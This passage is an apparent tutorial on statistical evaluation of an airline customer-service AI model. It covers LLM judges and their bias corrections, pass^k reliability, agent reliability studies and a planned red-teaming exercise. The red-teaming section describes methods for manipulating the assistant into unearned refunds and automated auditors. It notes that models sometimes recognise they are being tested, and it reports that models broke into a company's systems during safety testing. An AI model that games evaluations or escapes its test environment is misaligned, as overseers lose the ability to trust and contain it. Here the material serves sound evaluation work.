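So 46 passes out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of 3% and with one of 19%. The airline could reasonably leave the assistant to handle late refunds in the first case and would probably take them away from it in the second. (What a run without any failures proves is a question for the section on spot checks.)

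Miller recommends intervals based on the central limit theorem and Bowyer and colleagues argue against them, but they disagree mostly about how large the evaluation set must be. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula works with thousands of questions, but decline to give a minimum. At 400 cases, its interval differs from the Wilson interval by less than half a point. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use anything else for a single pass rate. Related cases in a small set are harder to handle. Even Miller's clustered standard error was too small for them, and of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried, only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked at every size.

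### Comparing two models

The airline also tries model B on the same 400 conversations, and it passes 380, or 95%. If the airline treats the two results as unrelated, the variances add and the three-point lead has a margin of error of 3.4 points, so the models appear tied.

But both models answered the same questions, some of which are hard for any model. A *paired comparison* cancels this shared difficulty by using the difference between the models on each case. Suppose both models pass 362 cases and both fail 14, while model B alone passes 18 and model A alone passes 6. The 376 cases on which they agree don't show which is better. The other 24 split 18 to 6, and a fair coin tossed 24 times would give a split at least that lopsided only about 2% of the time. The difference on each case is 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of 24/400 − 0.03² = 0.059. Model B leads by three points, give or take 2.4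 (two standard errors), so it is probably better.

Miller points out that pairing makes a comparison more precise without extra data. In Miller's invented example, a model named Dreadnought beats another named Galleon by about three points on two benchmarks and loses by 2.5 points on a third. After pairing and allowing for related questions, only Galleon's win is statistically significant, because the third benchmark has 5,000 questions and one of the others has 164. Counting wins would therefore favor Dreadnought on weak evidence.

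The same reasoning gives the number of cases to collect before a comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the airline needs about

n = 7.85 × (variance of the difference per case) / d²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real lead at 80%. For models that disagree as often as A and B do, detecting a three-point lead takes about 515 cases. With 400, the airline had roughly a 70% chance of detecting one. A one-point lead would take about 4,700 cases, which is more than the fares department is likely to mark.

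Miller calculates in a worked example that 969 questions are needed, and so advises that new evaluations have at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The example's stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 727. The advice is still a sensible order of magnitude for detecting a three-point difference.

People who skip this arithmetic often pick the wrong system. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran eight versions of a prompt on 120 customer-support tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets and chose the version with the best score, which was the wrong choice 43% of the time. A sound method could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws of 20 tickets, but in 97% of draws of 80. In Arawjo's simulations of small paired tests of this kind, an interval called Bonett–Price did better in the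 worst cases than the Bayesian one from Bowyer and colleagues. Like them, Arawjo warns against using the bootstrap for sets of fewer than 100 cases.

### When a language model does the marking

We have assumed so far that the marks are correct. Fares staff can mark 400 replies carefully, but they can't mark 10,000 a day, so many companies use a *judge model*, a language model that marks another model's outputs. The airline's judge would receive the passenger's message, the booking, the fare rule and the assistant's reply, and output "pass" or "fail". Other judges receive two replies and choose the better one.

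Judges have well-documented biases. When choosing between two replies, many favour one because of its position, either first or second, and some prefer longer replies. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that judges recognise and favour their own text, which later research links to how familiar the text is to the judge. The paper also describes two small judges that gave almost the same marks every time but agreed only weakly with a panel of people.

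Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured agreement with people on a large scale. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 judges from nine companies and collected about 541,000 judgements. MT-Bench asks which of two chatbot replies people preferred. JudgeBench asks which of two answers is objectively correct. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

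Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when two markers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as two unrelated markers would by chance. Position bias is the difference between one half and the share of wins that go to the reply shown first, when every pair is shown in both orders.

| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Agreement, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias |
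|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.29 | 0.192 |

The judges differ much more on matters of fact than on matters of preference, where they look alike. Whether a passenger may keep her return flight is a matter of fact, so the airline would learn little from a judge's MT-Bench score. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, yet it was almost perfectly consistent when it marked the same pairs again. Answer length had almost no effect on any judge, though Norman and colleagues tested only one set of instructions and switched off the models' built-in reasoning. Newer models have replaced the best of these judges.

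Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.5 to chance agreement, but with three equally common verdicts (first, second, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out. They are still right to recommend correcting for chance. If 92% of the airline's replies are good, a judge that passes every reply agrees with the staff 92% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

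A high kappa isn't enough either. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems and counted how often a biased judge's raw marks produced a "significant" difference. With pass/fail marks, a judge with a kappa of 0.81, usually described as almost perfect, could still produce false alarms in about 37% of comparisons, because kappa counts mistakes without regard to which system they favour. A judge that makes few random mistakes but slightly prefers one system's style will rate that system as better, and more data will only make that result look more certain.

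Arawjo illustrates this with artificial data on a tool that gives feedback after practice job interviews. A student adds rules for plain writing, which raise the true quality by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shorten the text, and the judge gives higher scores to longer text. On 60 cases, the judge's scores show almost no difference (−0.08 points), although its agreement with human marks is 0.83. The student then marks 15 random cases from each version and corrects for the judge's errors, which gives an estimate of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

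### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

One correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. Let q1 be the *sensitivity*, the chance that the judge passes a good reply, and q0 the *specificity*, the chance that it fails a bad one. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge passes a share q1 of the good replies and, by mistake, a share 1 − q0 of the bad ones:

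observed = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 84% of all replies, including 90% of the good ones (q1 = 0.9), and correctly fails 70% of the bad ones (q0 = 0.7). The true share of good replies is (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.90. Of 1,000 replies, then, 900 are good, and the judge passes 810 of them. It also passes 30 of the 100 bad ones, which makes 840, or 84%.

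The judge measured a failure rate of 16% when the true rate was 10%. It would overrate a bad assistant, passing 60% of replies if only half were good. Its two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true pass rate is 75%. At any other true pass rate, the measured rate is closer to 75% than the true rate is. With these error rates, a true gap of ten points between two models also shrinks to a measured gap of six.

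The airline has to estimate q1 and q0 from replies that both the judge and staff have marked, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. Dividing by q0 + q1 − 1 makes the errors larger, especially when the judge is hardly better than chance, because the divisor is then close to zero.

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, avoids estimating the two error rates. It takes the judge's average on many outputs and adds the average gap between human and judge on a few:

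estimate = judge's pass rate on the many + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the few

Suppose the judge marks 10,000 replies and passes 84%. Staff and the judge both mark another 200, drawn at random from the same days. The staff pass 178 of them (89%) and the judge passes 166 (83%). The gap is six percentage points, so the estimated pass rate is 84% plus six points, or 90%. This is higher than the staff's 89% because the judge passed a slightly smaller share of the 200 than of the 10,000, which suggests the 200 were a little harder.

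A refined version, PPI++, starts from the staff's average and moves it only part of the way:

estimate = staff's rate on the few + λ × (judge's rate on the many − judge's rate on the few)

The weight λ is close to 0 for a useless judge and close to 1 for an excellent one, and the software sets it to the value that gives the smallest error. To compare the methods on the airline's numbers, suppose the staff and the judge disagree on 24 of the 200 replies. The judge fails 18 that the staff pass, and passes 6 that the staff fail.

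| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 replies | 84.0% | 0.7 points, but around the wrong value |
| Staff alone, 200 replies | 89.0% | 4.3 points |
| Correction from q1 and q0 | 90.6% | 7.1 points |
| PPI | 90.0% | 4.8 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.43) | 89.4% | 3.7 points |

Here the first two corrections are less precise than using the human marks alone, because this judge's mistakes add more noise than its 10,000 marks remove. Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for their correction to beat human marking alone. If the judge is equally good at recognising good and bad replies, it must be right about 93% of the time on each when the true pass rate is 90%, and about 98% of the time when the true pass rate is 98%. A judge therefore helps least when the assistant rarely fails, unless the judge is very accurate.

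In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, with large random samples, PPI never has a larger variance than the correction from q1 and q0, and that the two variances are equal only when the judge is perfect. For pass/fail marks, PPI++ with the best weight does as well as any standard method can. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, the correction from q1 and q0 gave intervals roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

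Another test used real votes from people who had compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models on the website Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and the methods were given human votes for a random 10% of the comparisons. In some cases, none of the raw judge's 90% intervals from 1,000 repetitions contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. The intervals from q1 and q0 were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be of practical use.

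That result clearly favors PPI++, but not the judges. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human votes, and the ordinary formula would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide from those votes alone. Both judges were close to guessing on some of the pairs, so they probably added nothing.

A better judge does help. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how many of the top four results in a product search were relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding marks from the judge Claude 3 Sonnet cut it to 3.50, about the same as having 48 labelled searches. Marks on 3,000 more searches helped almost as much as marks on 60,000, because at 3,000 nearly all the remaining error came from the small labelled set. The judge alone couldn't separate three versions of a working search system,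 but combining 100 human labels with 8,400 judge marks gave an order that a live test with customers then confirmed.

Arawjo gives a formula for predicting the gain. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the humans' marks, and humans mark n of the N outputs, their marks combined with the judge's are equivalent to about n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)) human marks alone. In the airline's example ρ² is 0.27, so 200 staff marks are equivalent to 273. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which is equivalent to about 50% more marks, and to drop the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. The humans should mark at least 30 randomly chosen outputs for each system. Anyone adjusting the judge's instructions should use cases that aren't part of the measurement, as with the assistant itself.

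### When the corrections fail

Both corrections assume that what the airline learned about the judge still holds for the replies it now wants to measure. Suppose staff check the judge on ordinary days, when 90% of replies are good, and find q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7. The judge's pass rate is then six points below the true one. During a storm, the true pass rate falls to 70%. The judge passes 90% of the good replies and 30% of the bad ones, or 72% in all.

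PPI adds the old six points and gives 78%. PPI++ relies even more on the ordinary days and gives about 85%. The correction from q1 and q0 gives the correct rate, (0.72 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 70%. Lee and colleagues prove that their correction, unlike PPI, stays unbiased whenever only the true pass rate changes. The comparison by Chen and colleagues doesn't show this advantage because they drew the human labels from the same data they were measuring.

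But a storm probably also changes the judge's error rates. It brings more partly used tickets, and a missing deadline is easier to overlook than a wrong refund. If the judge now fails only half of the bad replies, it passes 78% of all replies. The correction from q1 and q0 then gives 80%, ten points too high, and PPI gives 84%. No formula applied to the old marks can correct this, so the airline needs staff to mark a random sample of storm-day replies.

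The judge can also err differently on different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was really 4.8 points better. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, for which q0 + q1 − 1 was only 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's. These were the estimates of Gemma's lead:

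| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One q1 and q0 for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate q1 and q0 for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the judge's scores with the same error rates for both models made a confident but wrong answer worse. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval also missed the true value. On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates for the two models looked similar enough to share, but the shared correction still put Gemma about nine points behind when the two models were practically tied.

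Biology was a bad case because the models were weak and the judge could barely mark one of them. A stronger judge would probably do better, but the airline can't know whether its own judge does without checking. Fiedler recommends reporting q0 + q1 − 1 for each model, along with the difference between models and its uncertainty, and making a weaker claim when these numbers look bad. The airline's staff would therefore need to mark replies from both model A and model B, even though sharing one set of marks would halve the work.

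All of this assumes that the staff's marks are correct. If some are wrong, q1 and q0 measure how well the judge agrees with the staff, which may differ from how well it recognises correct replies. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that one can correct for this if the human error rates are known and if, for replies of the same true quality, the humans' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. Both conditions are hard to meet. To learn how often the staff are wrong, the airline would need somebody more reliable to check at least a sample of their marks.

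Suppose 90% of replies are good, but staff overlook the missing deadline in a quarter of the bad ones. They will pass 92.5% of all replies, and the PPI estimate will settle around 92.5% no matter how many replies they mark. If the judge's instructions contain the same misreading of the fare rule, the judge will make the same mistakes, and its agreement with the staff will look excellent.

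## Repeated runs and reworded questions

The airline has so far sent each test question to its assistant once, which is enough to estimate the overall failure rate. But the assistant's answers can vary between runs, so one correct answer doesn't show that the next passenger in the same situation will also get the right answer.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

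pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, the two move apart quickly:

| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 43.0% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 18.5% |

Pass@k suits a programmer who can have a model write ten versions of a program, run automatic tests on them and keep one that works. The airline has no automatic test for a reply about a refund, and the passenger sees only one reply. If the airline moves a flight by four hours and four passengers ask for their money back, all four should get the right answer. If each reply has a 90% chance of being right, all four will be right about two times in three.

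The same arithmetic applies to a task with many steps, each of which has to go right. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model that is right 96 to 98% of the time can still fail most such tasks. At 97% per step, with no chance to recover from a mistake, it would fail just over half of all 23-step tasks.

### The same average from different failures

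Suppose two assistants each have a 90% pass rate on 100 cases. The first always fails the same ten cases. The second has a 90% chance of passing each case. After one run, each has about ten failures, and the airline can't tell which kind of assistant it has. If the airline runs the cases again, the first assistant fails the same ten. The second fails about ten, but only about one of them is a case it failed before. Pass^4 is 90% for the first assistant and 65.6% for the second.

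A real assistant is likely to be a mixture. Suppose the airline runs its 100 cases about partly used tickets five times each:

| Correct replies out of five | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 70 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |

Of the 500 replies, 400 are right, so the failure rate is still 20%. But pass^5 is 70%, because only 70 of the 100 cases passed all five times, and pass@5 is 88%, because 88 passed at least once.

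The 12 cases that failed every time probably have an identifiable cause. Perhaps the assistant isn't given the outbound flight's departure time, so it can't work out the deadline for keeping the return flight. Asking again won't help, so the airline has to supply the missing information, correct the instructions or give these cases to staff.

In the 18 cases with mixed results, the assistant can give the right reply but doesn't do so reliably. The airline could run the assistant several times and send the most common answer. If each attempt is right 90% of the time, the majority of three independent attempts is right 97.2% of the time. In the table, voting would usually help the ten cases with three or four correct replies, but it would hurt the eight with one or two, where the wrong answer usually wins. Voting also costs several times as much, and it works only when each reply contains a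 decision that a program can compare, such as "full refund" or "no refund".

Repeated runs do little to make the estimate of the overall failure rate more precise. With one run of the 100 cases, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points. Five runs reduce it only to about 3.5, because most of the variation comes from which cases the airline picked. Marking 500 different cases once takes the same work as marking five runs of 100, and reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. Five runs also can't show that the assistant is reliable on a single case, since a case it gets right 90% of the time will pass all five runs 59% of the time.

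An engineer can make the runs more alike by setting the temperature to zero, but a reply that was wrong half the time may then be wrong every time for that exact message. Passengers also rarely send exactly the same message. One writes "you moved my flight 4 hrs, do i get my money back" and another "departure is now 18:00 instead of 14:00, can I have a refund?" A *paraphrase test* runs both versions and checks whether the assistant answers both correctly. Someone has to confirm that both versions have the same right answer.

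### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released on November 24, 2026, combines repeated runs with reworded questions. It has 544 elementary prompts in 136 families. Each family has one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Others test simple arithmetic or whether the model follows an instruction about format.

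The main score is *family pass^4*. According to Faisal, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 right answers in total. The team sampled each prompt six times, with no system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), web search or code. With six samples, pass^4 is usually calculated as the share of all possible sets of four in which every answer is correct. If five of the six answers are correct, only 5 of the 15 sets qualify, so a single wrong answer would reduce a prompt's credit by two thirds. *Family pass@4* is more lenient and requires only one success in four attempts.

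Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96 to 98% of prompts right on a single run and reached 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. On family pass^4, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Even the weakest scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, so nearly all the lost credit came from inconsistency rather than inability.

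Astra got 97.8% of single answers right and completed 92.4% of families, each of which required sixteen correct answers in a row. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have completed only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), so the errors must cluster. Nearly all of them are in about one family in thirteen, and within those families more than a quarter of the answers are wrong. Astra is therefore closer to the assistant with a few bad cases than to the one that slips at random, and someone could look for what those families have in common.

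Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that 31% of wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, and that 23% miscounted objects. But 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, which gave the models more chances to make such errors. Allowing for that, models were wrong about twice as often on prompts with images as on text alone, or somewhat more. More time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols. An airline whose passengers send photographs of their boarding passes should therefore test those photographs separately.

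These figures don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose seed questions that had made a model fail. They started from widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes and then wrote new questions. In May and June 2026 they ran each candidate four times on each of five models, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This excluded questions that all five models answered correctly every time, and most everyday questions may be of that kind. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could relate to it and that a failure would look absurd. The exam is therefore a challenge set, in the sense used for the airline's cases.

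The filter let in some questions that models rarely fail. A question that every model gets right 95% of the time still has a 64% chance of producing at least one error in 20 answers. At 99%, the chance is 18%. The filter may also have affected the ranking. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share the weaknesses of their predecessors, the exam is probably a little harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's.

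People also make mistakes. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but their average accuracy on one attempt was 90.8%. The best models scored higher on single runs, though their scores cover all the prompts, not only the seeds. Many people would probably also make at least one mistake in 16 answers.

### The Princeton study of AI agents

The exam's prompts each need one answer. An agent that looks up bookings and issues refunds has more ways to be unreliable, and Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure them. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics:

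| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, when data arrives in a different format, and when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and how close it is to the actual outcomes (the Brier score) |
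| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations do |

The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. The other was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed the check for faulty answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available.

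The researchers ran three more tests. In the first, they gave the agents five paraphrases of each task, written by GPT-4o. In the second, the fault test, they made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, for example by blocking a login. In the third, they changed the format of the data, such as the order of fields or the way dates are written. The agents also rated their own confidence after each task.

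*Outcome consistency* starts with the share p̂ of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The variance of those results is p̂(1 − p̂), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

consistency on one task = 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂) = (2p̂ − 1)²

The overall score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The airline's 100 cases on partly used tickets would score 0.85, because 82 of them had the same result in every run.

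An agent that always fails also scores 1 for consistency, so the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it. Using five runs also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but chance agreement between the runs raises its average score to 0.2.

Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low for all the models and did not reliably improve in the newest ones on both benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computation varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

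Rewording a request affected agents more than breaking their tools. Most agents coped well with failed tools and rearranged data, but the accuracy they lost when a request was reworded varied substantially between models, and the latest models showed only modest improvement. With ordinary software, one might expect errors to cause more trouble than wording. However, the injected faults may have been easy ones, since they cover only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

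The robustness score could also understate the problem. It is the accuracy on the changed tasks divided by the accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. If new wording makes an agent fail five tasks it used to pass and pass five it used to fail, its accuracy is unchanged and it gets a perfect score, even though the wording changed ten results. The airline should compare results case by case, as it did when comparing two models.

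The results for stated confidence were mixed. *Calibration* is good if, for example, an agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. The researchers grouped tasks by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and success rate. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones, and Claude models did particularly well.

*Discrimination* is how often, across pairs of one success and one failure, the agent was more confident about the success. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to check. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than older ones. An airline that hopes to use stated confidence to decide which replies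 staff should see first needs good discrimination on its own cases, which good calibration or a good result on another task doesn't guarantee.

The most capable models broke rules less often. On the τ-bench tasks, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score, which combines the other three dimensions, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of new models, that score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

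These results come from two benchmarks, one of which has only 26 tasks. For each benchmark, the researchers used a single *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the tools' results. They acknowledge that another scaffold could produce qualitatively different results. A better one might retry failed steps or check an action before taking it, so some of the inconsistency may come from the scaffold rather than the model. The researchers also relied on a language model to judge safety violations. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may have led them to overestimate the consistency of agents that need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

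### Whether better models make this unnecessary

Separate measures of reliability are useful while models still make mistakes, because equally accurate agents can differ in how predictably they fail. These measures would be redundant for a model that is always right, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully state full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but argue that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks.

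Given enough runs, an agent with accuracy a can have an outcome consistency anywhere from (2a − 1)² to 1. The formula gives the minimum if the agent is equally accurate on every task, and 1 if it always passes some tasks and always fails the others. The best agent on the clean airline tasks had an accuracy of 83.1%, which allows a consistency from about 0.44 to 1. At 99%, accuracy nearly determines consistency, because the range is only 0.96 to 1.

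Humanity's First Exam suggests that even top models with similar single-run accuracy can differ in consistency. Its top five models scored within about two percentage points of each other on single runs but up to 12 points apart on family pass^4. High accuracy on one wording also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another, which is a further reason to keep the two measurements separate.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that models will stay far from perfect accuracy because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This argument applies less to the airline, because its refund questions don't get harder when someone publishes a new test. On questions about refund rules, the assistant fails about 0.5% of the time, so pass^4 must be between 98.0% and 99.5%, and repeated runs would add little. On partly used tickets, it fails 20% of the time and pass^4 could be anywhere from 41% to 80%,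 so the airline should rerun and reword those questions.

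## Red-teaming as a search for failures

The airline's tests so far have used questions that somebody chose before seeing how the assistant would answer. Rerunning and rewording the same 400 cases won't reveal a failure in a situation that nobody thought of. In red-teaming, a tester sends a message, reads the reply, guesses where the assistant might go wrong and writes the next message to test that guess.

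Red-teaming takes its name from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. Much of the published work on red-teaming language models is about misuse, such as people seeking help with weapons. But honest passengers run into failures too, like the man who asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The airline therefore has its testers look for wrong refunds, invented policies and missed deadlines, as well as for ways to talk the assistant into giving refunds that aren't owed.

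A representative evaluation set contains cases that resemble what passengers ask, whereas red-team testers choose inputs they expect to make the assistant fail. Suppose the airline's testers make 4,000 attempts and the assistant fails in 200 of them, or 5%. The estimate from the representative set was 1.85% for an ordinary day. More skilful testers would have found a rate above 5% in the same assistant. The airline can't convert the testers' result into a failure rate for passengers because it doesn't know how much more often testers send each message than passengers do.

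Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this kind of red-teaming as an "existence proof". It produces examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to look for, without estimating how common they are.

### Testers, models and automated auditors

The oldest method is to ask people to look for failures. Experts know which cases are difficult, so a fares clerk will try a ticket to which two rules apply. A crowd knows less but is more varied. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an early study published in 2022 by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, had crowdworkers try to get harmful replies from models of several sizes. The researchers released 38,961 of these attacks. Among models trained on human feedback, the larger ones were harder to get harmful replies from, while the other types showed no clear trend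 with size.

Red-teaming has since drawn larger crowds. The security startup Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long competition with the UK's AI Security Institute, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 anonymous models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and the organisers paid $171,800 in prizes.

A language model can write test messages much faster than people can. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to pick out the bad answers. The method found tens of thousands of varied failures. Some could easily happen to an honest user, such as the chatbot inappropriately telling people to contact real phone numbers and email addresses. They presented the method as a complement to manual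 testing and didn't claim that it would find every serious problem.

Automated auditors hold whole conversations. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a short instruction written by a person, such as "find out whether the assistant invents a policy when a passenger is upset". An auditor model turns this into a scenario, plays the passenger and makes up the results of any database searches the assistant runs. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back a few messages and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for a list of worrying behaviours, and people read the worst ones. Petri 2.0, from January 2026, added scenarios and a check on how realistic they are, because models sometimes noticed that they were being tested. (How well Petri's results match real conversations is a matter for the section on replaying them.)

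An automated search can also narrow to the kinds of attack that already work. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three runs in which an attacking model learned from its results. By the twelfth round, attacks aimed at the same behaviour were 37 to 39% less varied than at the start, and their success rate was higher. The loss of variety was smaller after correcting for message length, and the experiment had no comparison runs that could show the cause. But a buyer who saw only the rising success rate would think the search was improving and would not know that it was also trying a narrower range of attacks.

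### A full exercise on the airline's assistant

Suppose the airline has three weeks before it releases a new version of its assistant. It first sets the scope of the test: testers may send any message a passenger could send about any refund or rebooking, but may not attack the airline's servers. They use the exact version due for release, connected to a copy of the booking system so that a successful attempt doesn't pay out real money. The airline also needs to check that the test setup is isolated from real systems. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, during safety testing.

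Next, the fares department has to write down what counts as a failure, before testing starts. It can reuse the criteria from the evaluation set, and it adds two more, for revealing another passenger's booking and for granting money that the rules don't allow. Without written criteria, someone who has spent an afternoon trying to break the assistant will be tempted to count any odd reply as a failure, and a manager who wants to release on time will be tempted to dismiss real failures.

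The airline then picks 12 testers: four fares clerks, two people from its fraud team, and six employees from other departments who know no more about fare rules than a passenger does. Each spends 25 hours on the task, for 300 hours in all. For every attempt, they log the booking, the full conversation, the version of the assistant and the time spent. Unsuccessful attempts matter as much as successful ones, because without them nobody can later work out how hard the testers looked.

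Each apparent failure then goes to a fares clerk who didn't find it. If the clerk agrees that the reply breaks a criterion, the team runs the same conversation another 20 times. The original failure doesn't count towards the result, because the team would not be rerunning the conversation if it had gone well. The team also shortens the message piece by piece, for as long as the assistant keeps failing, to find out which part matters. Finally it rates the harm separately from how often the failure recurs. Here are four invented findings:

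| Finding | Failures in 20 reruns | Harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| When two passengers share a booking and one misses the outbound flight, the assistant says both return flights are safe | 20 | A passenger loses the flight home | Hold the release |
| The assistant invents a "compassion voucher" for a passenger who mentions a death in the family | 7 | The airline may have to honour it | Hold the release |
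| The assistant states a refund in the wrong currency | 1 | Usually small | Fix it and retest |
| The assistant answers stiffly when a passenger swears | 12 | None under the criteria | No action |

A single rerun of the prompt that produced the currency error would probably have gone well, and the team would have dismissed a real finding. Even after 20 reruns with one failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24% by the Wilson method.

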